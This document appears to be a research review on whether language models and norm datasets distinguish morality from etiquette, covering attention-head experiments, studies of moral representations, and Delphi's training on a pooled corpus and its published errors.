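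The method depends on annotators reporting harm accurately, but some may look for a victim only after condemning the act, as participants may have done with the spitting story. One child in Haidt's study explained hesitantly that the pieces of flag might clog the drain. If many annotators did this, a difference in values would look like a difference in beliefs about harm. A builder could check by removing the supposed harm from the question, such as asking people in Bhubaneswar whether a widow could eat fish that had no effect on her desires. Anyone who still said no would be objecting for some other reason.

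The distinction also affects the advice a system should give. If the rule against widows eating fish rests on a belief about the effects of eating it, the system can explain that belief to a widow who asks, and she can decide whether she shares it. If people would condemn her for eating fish even without that belief, she has no factual question to settle, and the system can only tell her who objects and how strongly.

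## Whether language models judge morals and manners differently

Before a builder trains a language model on a norm dataset, the model has usually learned from text in which people complain about both violence and bad manners. If that text has already taught it to treat the two differently, separate datasets for morals and manners may add little. If the model judges both with the same internal mechanisms, a builder could argue for pooling the data because the model already works that way, or for separating the data to correct this.

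### An early test of GPT-4's explanations

Eyal Aharoni had tested offenders on the moral-conventional distinction before using it to study a language model. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 five moral transgressions, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, and five conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 and 68 philosophy students each explained in a few sentences why the acts were or were not wrong. For each act, the researchers showed 286 American adults GPT-4's answer beside a high-quality student answer. The adults did not know that a computer had written any of the answers.

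Participants preferred GPT-4's answers, more strongly for moral transgressions than for conventional ones. On a scale from −5 (GPT-4 always better) to 5 (the student always better), the median was −0.90 for moral transgressions and −0.40 for conventional ones. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified the computer's answer about 73% of the time for conventional transgressions and 70% for moral ones.

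These results measure readers' opinions of GPT-4's writing, and the students may have written better answers about funerals than about robbery. Nobody asked GPT-4 whether a T-shirt would be acceptable at a funeral if the family had requested casual dress, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 drew the moral-conventional distinction.

### How to test what an attention head does

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it judges violence and manners by the same process. To find out, they have to intervene in its computation.

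A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last one. Each layer also has components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 512 attention heads.

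A model is more likely to continue the prompt "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" with a word like "good" and the prompt "Mocking a crying child at the playground is" with a word like "bad". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save the output of one attention head. They then run it on the second prompt, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the verdict on mocking moves toward "good", the head carries information that affects the verdict. They repeat this for every head in the model.

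*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Davide Liga and colleagues, applies this method to 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models have 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers scored each answer by adding the probabilities of 14 approving words and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones.

They then worked out how much of the total effect came from particular heads. Suppose that, for one pair of prompts, copying each head in turn changes the score by amounts that add up to 4, ignoring signs, and that the changes from ten of those heads add up to 0.8. The ten heads' share for that pair is 20%. If their share averages 20% on moral pairs and 16% on pairs about other norms, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means that the heads account for the same share of the effect for other norms as for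 morality.

For each model, Liga and colleagues tested the ten heads whose effect on moral phrases had most exceeded their effect on neutral ones, such as phrases about the weather, in an older set. These heads were good candidates for being reserved for morality, but the older comparison had exaggerated the difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads seemed to have a larger effect on the moral phrases. When the researchers instead compared moral phrases with phrases about other norms in the same sentence form, the average effects were almost equal. If a study compares morality only with neutral text, machinery that judges conduct in general, or even responds to a certain sentence form, can therefore look specific to morality.

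### The phrases and the people who checked them

Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs whose two versions differ by one to three tokens. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, said which version was better and whether anyone's conduct was in question. They also rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended answer on both the better version and the broad category.

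| Category | Example of a better and a worse version | Pairs kept | Average moral rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 of 89 | 2.8 |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 22 of 24 | 0.3 |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 of 41 | 0.1 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming or hacking the hedges at a historic mansion | 24 of 24 | 0.0 |
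| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 of 24 | 0.5 |
| Description only | A harvest after steady rain or after severe drought | 40 of 40 | – |

The annotators were all fluent but non-native English speakers. They agreed closely on how moral a difference was (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less closely on how much it was about etiquette (0.68). For the comparison with etiquette alone, the researchers used only the 18 pairs that at least four annotators rated as mainly about etiquette.

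The instructions defined the moral standard as effects on other people, which is close to Turiel's view. In most of the rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Rejecting them made sense for this experiment, but it left clear examples, like those in the early studies of children, and removed the mixed cases that give dataset builders the most trouble. Running a blender at 5am, for example, might well have been rejected.

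### The same heads for morals and manners

In most prompts, two sentences came before the phrase, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. The phrase ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The table gives the ratios for all 14 models together, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Ending in "is morally" | Ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs against all other norms | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
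| Moral pairs against etiquette alone | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.05) | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.04) |

The ten heads contribute about as much to judgments of manners as to judgments of morals. Without the word "morally", they contribute slightly less for morals than for other norms, but Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of this size as negligible. When they kept "morally" and dropped the two introductory sentences, the ratio rose to 1.12, which is also within their limit.

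A head might carry information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also replaced the ten heads' output with its average over all the prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the typical model lost 23% of its preference for the better version of a moral pair and 28% for pairs about other norms. Replacing ten random heads removed about 1%. On text by other writers, 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, the test built around moral theories, replacing the original ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the score difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts.

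These heads give little support to Sripada and Stich's theory that one mechanism handles both manners and morals, because they serve a much wider range of judgments than that mechanism would. They contribute the same share to judgments about prudence, which Sripada and Stich place outside the norm system, and about badly cut hedges. When the word "morally" is left out, they contribute as much for phrases about luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, which don't involve anyone's conduct. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general circuit for evaluation. The shared heads therefore don't give builders a reason to put manners and morals on one scale, since the same reasoning would put hedges on it too.

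The result doesn't count against Turiel either, because his evidence comes mainly from what children say after an experimenter lifts a rule. Liga and colleagues only asked the models for a verdict on each act, without lifting any rules. A model could use the same heads to judge both hitting and wearing pajamas to school as bad, yet still judge pajamas differently at a school that allows them.

### What the models register about the kind of norm

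The same models contain information about which kind of norm a phrase involves. Liga and colleagues ended each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "manners" and "safety". After five example sentences that introduced these labels, each model gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81 to 92% of the phrases, compared with 54 to 76% without the examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

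Overall, the models labeled etiquette correctly 84% of the time, and when they were wrong, they usually mistook it for aesthetics rather than morality. But these results only compare the probabilities of the label words with one another. The label words together received about a tenth of the total probability, so the models would usually have continued the sentence with something else.

Even when prompts ended in just "is" and did not request the category, a simple classifier could still identify it from the output of the ten heads in 83% of cases. It did equally well with ten random heads, so the information seems to be widespread in the model, not confined to the heads that matter for the verdict.

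To test whether the category affects the verdict, the researchers estimated the direction in the hidden state that makes moral words likelier than words for the other standards, then removed or altered it in the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%, and weakened the same preference in pairs about other norms by less or not at all. When the prompt contained "morally", only one model showed a larger effect on moral pairs than on the others.

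The models therefore represent mocking a child as a moral matter and avoiding a host as a matter of manners, but this distinction has little influence on how good or bad they rate each act. In clear cases like these, a domain label would mostly repeat information the model already has. Labels might still be useful if they taught the model to use the distinction. These experiments cannot show whether that would work, because they did not include training on labelled norms.

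Models might also recognize a phrase about greeting a host as etiquette from its topic alone. Liga and colleagues checked for this with matched phrases, such as "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and the same phrase about one's own seatbelt. They asked models what each phrase was a matter of. In 84% of the matched cases, the typical model gave moral words more probability for the version that endangered someone else than for the other version. That is good evidence that models distinguish morality from prudence by more than topic. None of the matched phrases compared morality with etiquette, so models might still identify manners by topic alone.

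### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

In everyday English, "wrong" can describe using the wrong fork or killing someone, and the adverb in a question can show which sense is meant. Liga and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores for the better and worse versions of a pair, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. When the phrase ended in "is", the typical gap was 0.71 for moral pairs and 0.68 for other norms. When it ended in "is morally", the gap for moral pairs rose to 1.00, while the gap for other norms barely changed, at 0.69.

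In the seven models the researchers checked, the word "socially" had a similar effect on etiquette, raising its typical gap from 0.77 to 1.64 times the gap for prudence, aesthetics and evidence. It also made moral pairs stand out from the other norms about as much as "morally" did.

A dataset or test that asks only whether an act is good or bad may therefore show the least difference between morals and other norms. A builder who combines them in one dataset could recover some of that difference by asking about each act twice, once with "morally" and once with "socially". But "socially" makes both manners and morals stand out, so a strong response to that question would not show whether the act is a matter of manners or of morals.

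The wording can also mislead researchers who search a model for moral concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks the hidden state into recurring patterns, called features. The features that had seemed moral in the older phrases responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. Descriptive phrases with that ending, including one about a harvest, activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did.

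### Small models and short phrases

The largest of the 14 models has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The pattern was much the same from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, which makes it more plausible that the pattern continues at larger sizes, but models many times larger might have room for more specialised mechanisms. The evidence that the category slightly affects the verdict comes only from the smallest models.

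The prompts are also very different from requests for advice. Half of the models had been further trained to follow instructions, but Liga and colleagues gave them plain text to complete instead of a user's question in the usual chat format. The short English phrases are too brief to describe a host's permission, a foreign custom or a conflict between kindness and good manners.

The results were less consistent when the researchers had the models choose between two options labelled A and B. Removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other norms. So the finding about shared heads is firmest when models express verdicts in words such as "good" and "wrong". Even then, the ten heads account for only about a quarter of the preference, and some of the other components involved may be less evenly shared. In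 four Llama models, for example, disabling a few hundred neurons weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and left verdicts on other norms almost unchanged.

### Morals and social norms in models of up to 70 billion parameters

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It looked for the five themes of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and used breaches of social norms as a comparison, citing Turiel for the distinction between morality and convention. Each category had about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by a language model and reviewed by people.

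For each theme, they averaged the model's hidden states over the moral scenarios and subtracted the average for the social norms, which gave a direction along which the two groups differ. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content and measured how far each post's hidden state lay along that direction.

In the seven models without instruction training, all five themes were distinguishable from the comparison posts, but often only barely, with differences of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In a typical model, a randomly chosen moral post would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison post about 61% of the time for authority and 56% for loyalty, where chance is 50%. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest difference for each comparison, which probably inflates these figures. In one instruction-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fairness partly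 overlapped with the comparison group.

It is unclear how much of this separation is between morals and manners, because the paper describes the comparison posts as social-norm posts in some places and as "non-moral" in others. If the posts had nothing to do with social norms, the Reddit test shows only that models distinguish moral talk from other talk. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has a similar limitation. It found that directions for six moral themes share a common component in small open models, but each direction came from a comparison with neutral sentences, not with sentences about etiquette.

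Yu and colleagues also added their directions to the hidden state while models answered a questionnaire about moral values. The answers shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme, so the directions do affect models' answers about morality. The questionnaires did not cover table manners or dress, and adding the "care" direction might have changed verdicts on those too. The study is compatible with Liga and colleagues' findings, because a model can represent what a situation is about in one direction and still use shared components to evaluate it as good or bad.

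### Turiel's questions

The most direct test would be to ask language models what Turiel asked children: whether an act would still be wrong if it were allowed, or if it happened somewhere else. A search of recent preprints found no study that had done this with a current model.

Researchers have more often used tests based on Kohlberg's stages. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had other language models assign each response to a stage. The responses were overwhelmingly at stages five and six, whereas stage four is the most common among people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, reports that such high scores drop substantially when researchers change the language or wording of the prompt.

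Reasoning at a high stage in Kohlberg's scheme does not show that a model can distinguish morality from convention in Turiel's sense. A model might reason from universal principles about a mercy killing and still say that a pupil should wear a uniform at a school with no uniform rule.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, since the moral/conventional task takes only a few questions per act. It would need several wordings and languages, because the Kohlberg scores depend so much on both. The yes-or-no answers should also count for more than the reasons. Kasat found that some models systematically gave a justification that did not fit the action they chose, so a model that mentions harm may not be using harm to reach its verdict.

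If models passed the test on simple rules, builders could focus on rules that have authority independence without generality, or the reverse, such as the one against spitting in one's own glass. If models failed, examples in which someone lifts a rule would be an obvious addition to a dataset.

The researcher would have to avoid the standard examples about hitting and pajamas, because psychologists have published the expected answers for decades and models have probably trained on them. The researcher could instead use invented cases like those in the preschool experiments, such as Zelazo and colleagues' animal that feels pain when someone pets it. A model that had only memorised which acts psychologists call moral would probably say that petting the animal is fine.

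## What training on a mixed corpus did to a model

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on Commonsense Norm Bank, which puts manners and morals on one scale, so Delphi shows the effect of pooling them. They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had already had extra training on commonsense questions. Training it on Norm Bank took about three days.

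Delphi responds to any situation with a class, which can be positive, negative or discretionary (meaning the choice is up to the person), and a short phrase, such as "It's rude". It can also agree or disagree with a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists". If pooling blurred the line between manners and morals, the effect could appear in the class, the phrase or both.

### What the 92.8% measures

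Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged 92.8% of unseen examples correctly, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. The two figures measure different things. Delphi's equals the average of its two scores for phrases that people found plausible, while GPT-3's equals the average of two scores for choosing the right class without having seen any examples of the task.

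| Task | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations: choose among three classes | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% |
| Situations: negative or not | 93.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% |
| Situations: phrase, judged by people | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Statements: agree or disagree | 98.0% | 82.2% | 68.1% |
| Statements: phrase, judged by people | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

When GPT-3 was given 30 examples first, people accepted 82.8% of its phrases, ten points below Delphi. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues add a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. These are old models, so the comparison tells us little about current ones. It also favours Delphi, which was trained on more than a million items with labels from the same sources as the test.

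The larger problem for a dataset builder is that a single score can hide weak moral judgment. If a fifth of the test items were moral and the rest were etiquette, Delphi's 92.8% could mean that it got all the etiquette items right but only 64% of the moral ones, or all the moral items and 91% of the etiquette ones. A researcher could check by using the category labels in *Social Chemistry 101* to score the two groups separately.

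The first two rows of the table show that Delphi chose the wrong class for 19.6% of situations, but for only 6.5% when the researchers merged "positive" with "discretionary". About two thirds of its errors therefore came from confusing good acts with optional ones. On situations like those in its training data, Delphi seldom condemned an act that the annotators accepted, or accepted one that they condemned.

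### Rude, bad and wrong

Delphi's classes drop the distinction between manners and morals, but its phrases could have kept it. Jiang and colleagues published dozens of its answers.

| Situation | Delphi's phrase |
|---|---|
| Mowing the lawn late at night | It's rude |
| Mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour | It's rude |
| Driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car | It's bad |
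| Speaking loudly in a library | It's rude |
| Speaking loudly in a library after lying that it is on fire | It's rude |
| Ignoring the boss's phone call during working hours | It's wrong |
| Wearing a shirt to a funeral | It's okay |
| Wearing pajamas to a pajama party | It's expected |

Delphi's wording matches the moral-conventional distinction in some cases but not others. It labelled the night-time mowing, which disturbs the neighbours, "rude" and the act involving a stolen car "bad". But it also labelled using a stolen mower and falsely saying that a library is on fire "rude". It labelled ignoring the boss's call "wrong", though most people would consider that a much smaller offence than theft.

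Delphi may have associated "rude" with lawns and libraries, where complaints are usually about noise, and kept using the word there for other offences. The automatic scoring would not have caught this because it ignored such differences in wording. The examples do not show how often Delphi's wording goes wrong, because Jiang and colleagues chose them to illustrate its abilities. But they do show that a system relying on the word "rude" to identify etiquette would sometimes classify a theft as bad manners.

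### Changing the circumstances

Delphi was better at detecting when an ordinary rule stops applying. It classed mowing late at night as acceptable if the neighbours could not hear it, and speaking loudly in a library as acceptable if the library was no longer in use. The pajama party resembles Turiel's question about lifting a rule, since the host has replaced the usual dress code with another. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote by hand, with varying amounts of context, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, and GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.

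Delphi was less reliable about which circumstances can excuse a serious wrong. It answered, as most people would, that killing a bear was "wrong", that killing one to save a child was acceptable, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. But it also answered that committing genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

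Delphi's answers about torturing a cat probably depended more on the exact wording than on any general idea about witnesses. It said that torturing a cat was "okay" if other people didn't see it, which could suggest that it confused morals with manners, since eating with one's fingers offends only people who are watching. But it called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, even though nobody would see that either. Delphi was just as erratic about noise, calling drum practice "okay" at 12:15 in the afternoon but "rude" at 12:30.

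The model's answers about other countries were also uneven. It labeled kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but wrongly labeled it acceptable in Qatar. It also labeled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Mixing etiquette with morality may not have caused these mistakes, because a model trained on etiquette alone would have made them too if the annotators were mostly American.

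### Ketchup on a salad

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır tested Delphi through its public website in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). They gave it 16 short scenes from an earlier psychology study, each showing a breach of convention that was odd but not immoral. In one, a man puts ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. The study's 330 participants, aged 18 to 40, had given such scenes an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi classed 11 of the 16 as wrong, including the ketchup scene, and none as discretionary.

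Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi could not distinguish moral questions from matters of personal taste. Defenders of pooling could repeat that "negative" means only disapproval, but Delphi could have classed putting ketchup on a salad as discretionary, which fits better. At least a quarter of the situations in Norm Bank's validation set belonged to that class.

The result is the most direct evidence that a model trained on a pooled corpus over-condemns harmless oddities. It is surprising because Delphi scored 93.5% on Norm Bank and rarely made this mistake there. The most likely explanation is that people seldom write rules about ketchup on salads, so Delphi had seen few examples of strange behaviour that nobody minds. But sixteen scenes are a small sample, and Fraser and colleagues did not compare Delphi with a model trained only on moral rules. Such a model might also have condemned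 the ketchup, because it would have seen even fewer examples of harmless behaviour.

Delphi also condemned all five of the offensive but harmless acts from Haidt's study, such as eating a dead pet dog. Fraser and colleagues had expected it to accept them, because its answers to questionnaires about moral principles gave more weight to personal rights and freedoms, care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists find roughly this outlook among young, liberal, educated Americans, the kind of people who had supplied most of the training data. In Haidt's study, groups with a similar outlook were the least likely to condemn these acts.

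The questionnaires are weaker evidence than the scenes of what Delphi had learned. Fraser and colleagues had to rewrite questions meant for people, and Delphi's answers depended heavily on the wording. For example, it disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society, but also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. Only the first answer fits Turiel's account of morality, in which right and wrong don't depend on custom.

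Delphi's answers about harm were also inconsistent. It rejected every questionnaire item that justified hurting someone for a greater good, but it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of five. It did not approve of pushing a man in front of the streetcar. Many people answer the two streetcar cases the same way, so these answers may reflect the annotators' intuitions better than Delphi's questionnaire answers do.

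### Experiments on the training data

Researchers would need to train the same model on different proportions of etiquette and morality to find out whether mixing them caused any of this. Jiang and colleagues ran several experiments on Delphi's training, but none varied the proportion of etiquette.

Without the extra training on commonsense questions, the score for telling negative situations from others fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Starting from a much smaller model reduced it to 91.5%. A model trained on only 0.1% of the examples, roughly 1,400, still reached 86.9%, compared with 93.2% for one trained on the full set.

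The content of the examples could matter more than their number. Jiang and colleagues trained one model on simple situations, such as "ignoring", and another on a mixture that included more detailed ones, such as ignoring a friend's phone call during working hours. The second model trained on about a seventh as many examples but scored 89.7%, against 87.1% for the first. This supports including the circumstances of each rule in a dataset, whether or not the builder separates manners from morals.

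Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi's training helped with ETHICS. They gave Delphi and its predecessor, UNICORN, 100 examples from each part. For justice, duties and virtues, a model got credit only if it answered every question in a related group correctly, which kept those scores low.

| Part of ETHICS | Before Norm Bank (UNICORN) | After Norm Bank (Delphi) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 47.6% | 55.6% |
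| Duties | 24.7% | 49.6% |
| Virtues | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Well-being | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| Commonsense morality | 72.8% | 81.0% |

Scores rose in every part of the test, and also on a harder version of it. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because Norm Bank contains short items from the commonsense part. But it contains nothing from the other four parts, so training on a mixture of manners and morals improved the model's performance on questions about duty and justice, even with etiquette included. A model trained on the moral rules alone might have improved more, or it might have improved less if the everyday rules about promises and favours were what helped.

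Delphi+, a version that Jiang and colleagues trained on additional data, came closest to a change in the mixture. They had annotators correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, many of them about gender, race or religion. This produced some 200,000 new items, about a seventh of the number in the original training set.

Delphi misjudged 1.3% of about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi+ misjudged 0.7%. For groups defined by wealth or class, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0%. The score on Norm Bank hardly changed, from 93.5% to 93.4%, so a builder who looked only at that score would have missed the effect of the new data.

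Delphi+ shows that adding a modest amount of data on one moral subject can change a model's answers about that subject. Its training data still included all the everyday rules, so it isn't evidence of what removing the etiquette would do.

A proper test would train four copies of one model on the same number of rules. One copy would get moral rules, one etiquette rules, one a mixture of both, and one the same mixture with category labels. Each would then answer questions about salads, stolen mowers and what happens when someone in charge lifts the rule. Delphi's results with 1,400 examples suggest that the test would not need many examples. If the copy trained only on moral rules also condemned the ketchup, pooling would not be the cause. If the copy trained on the unlabelled mixture condemned it and the labelled copy did not, that would be good evidence that labels help.

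### Written rules beside the corpus

A developer can also add written principles to a model that has learned from examples. Jiang and colleagues argue that machine morality needs both, because examples capture the details of situations and principles can correct prejudices that many annotators share. They tried this in their journal article with a system called Delphi-Hybrid.

The system breaks a description into parts and paraphrases it. For "shooting a bear to save your child", it gets Delphi's verdicts on the whole act, on shooting a bear and on saving a child. It also applies rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, including prohibitions on killing, causing pain and deceiving. It then checks the verdicts for contradictions, keeps the largest consistent set, giving some verdicts more weight than others, and takes a majority vote.

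Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the public, and 2.0% less accurate on a sample of everyday cases from Norm Bank. Gert's principles barely cover matters like funeral clothes or noisy lawnmowers, so in practice the system relies on the corpus for etiquette and partly on the rules for morality. Olson and Forbus divided the two similarly, except that their principles always overrode testimony. In Delphi-Hybrid, Delphi's judgment of the original act counts three times as much as a single rule, so a mistake learned from the corpus can still determine the final judgment.

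The more a developer relies on written principles for serious matters, the less the mixture of norms in a training corpus should affect a model's judgments about those matters. The mixture would still affect its judgments about etiquette unless the principles also covered manners, or at least specified when to defer to local custom.

Norm datasets are still needed as tests alongside written principles, but a test that mixes etiquette with morality can penalise a model for correctly telling the two apart. If a model answers that the hosts may decide whether guests eat with their hands, a test that labels eating that way only as "bad" will mark the answer wrong.
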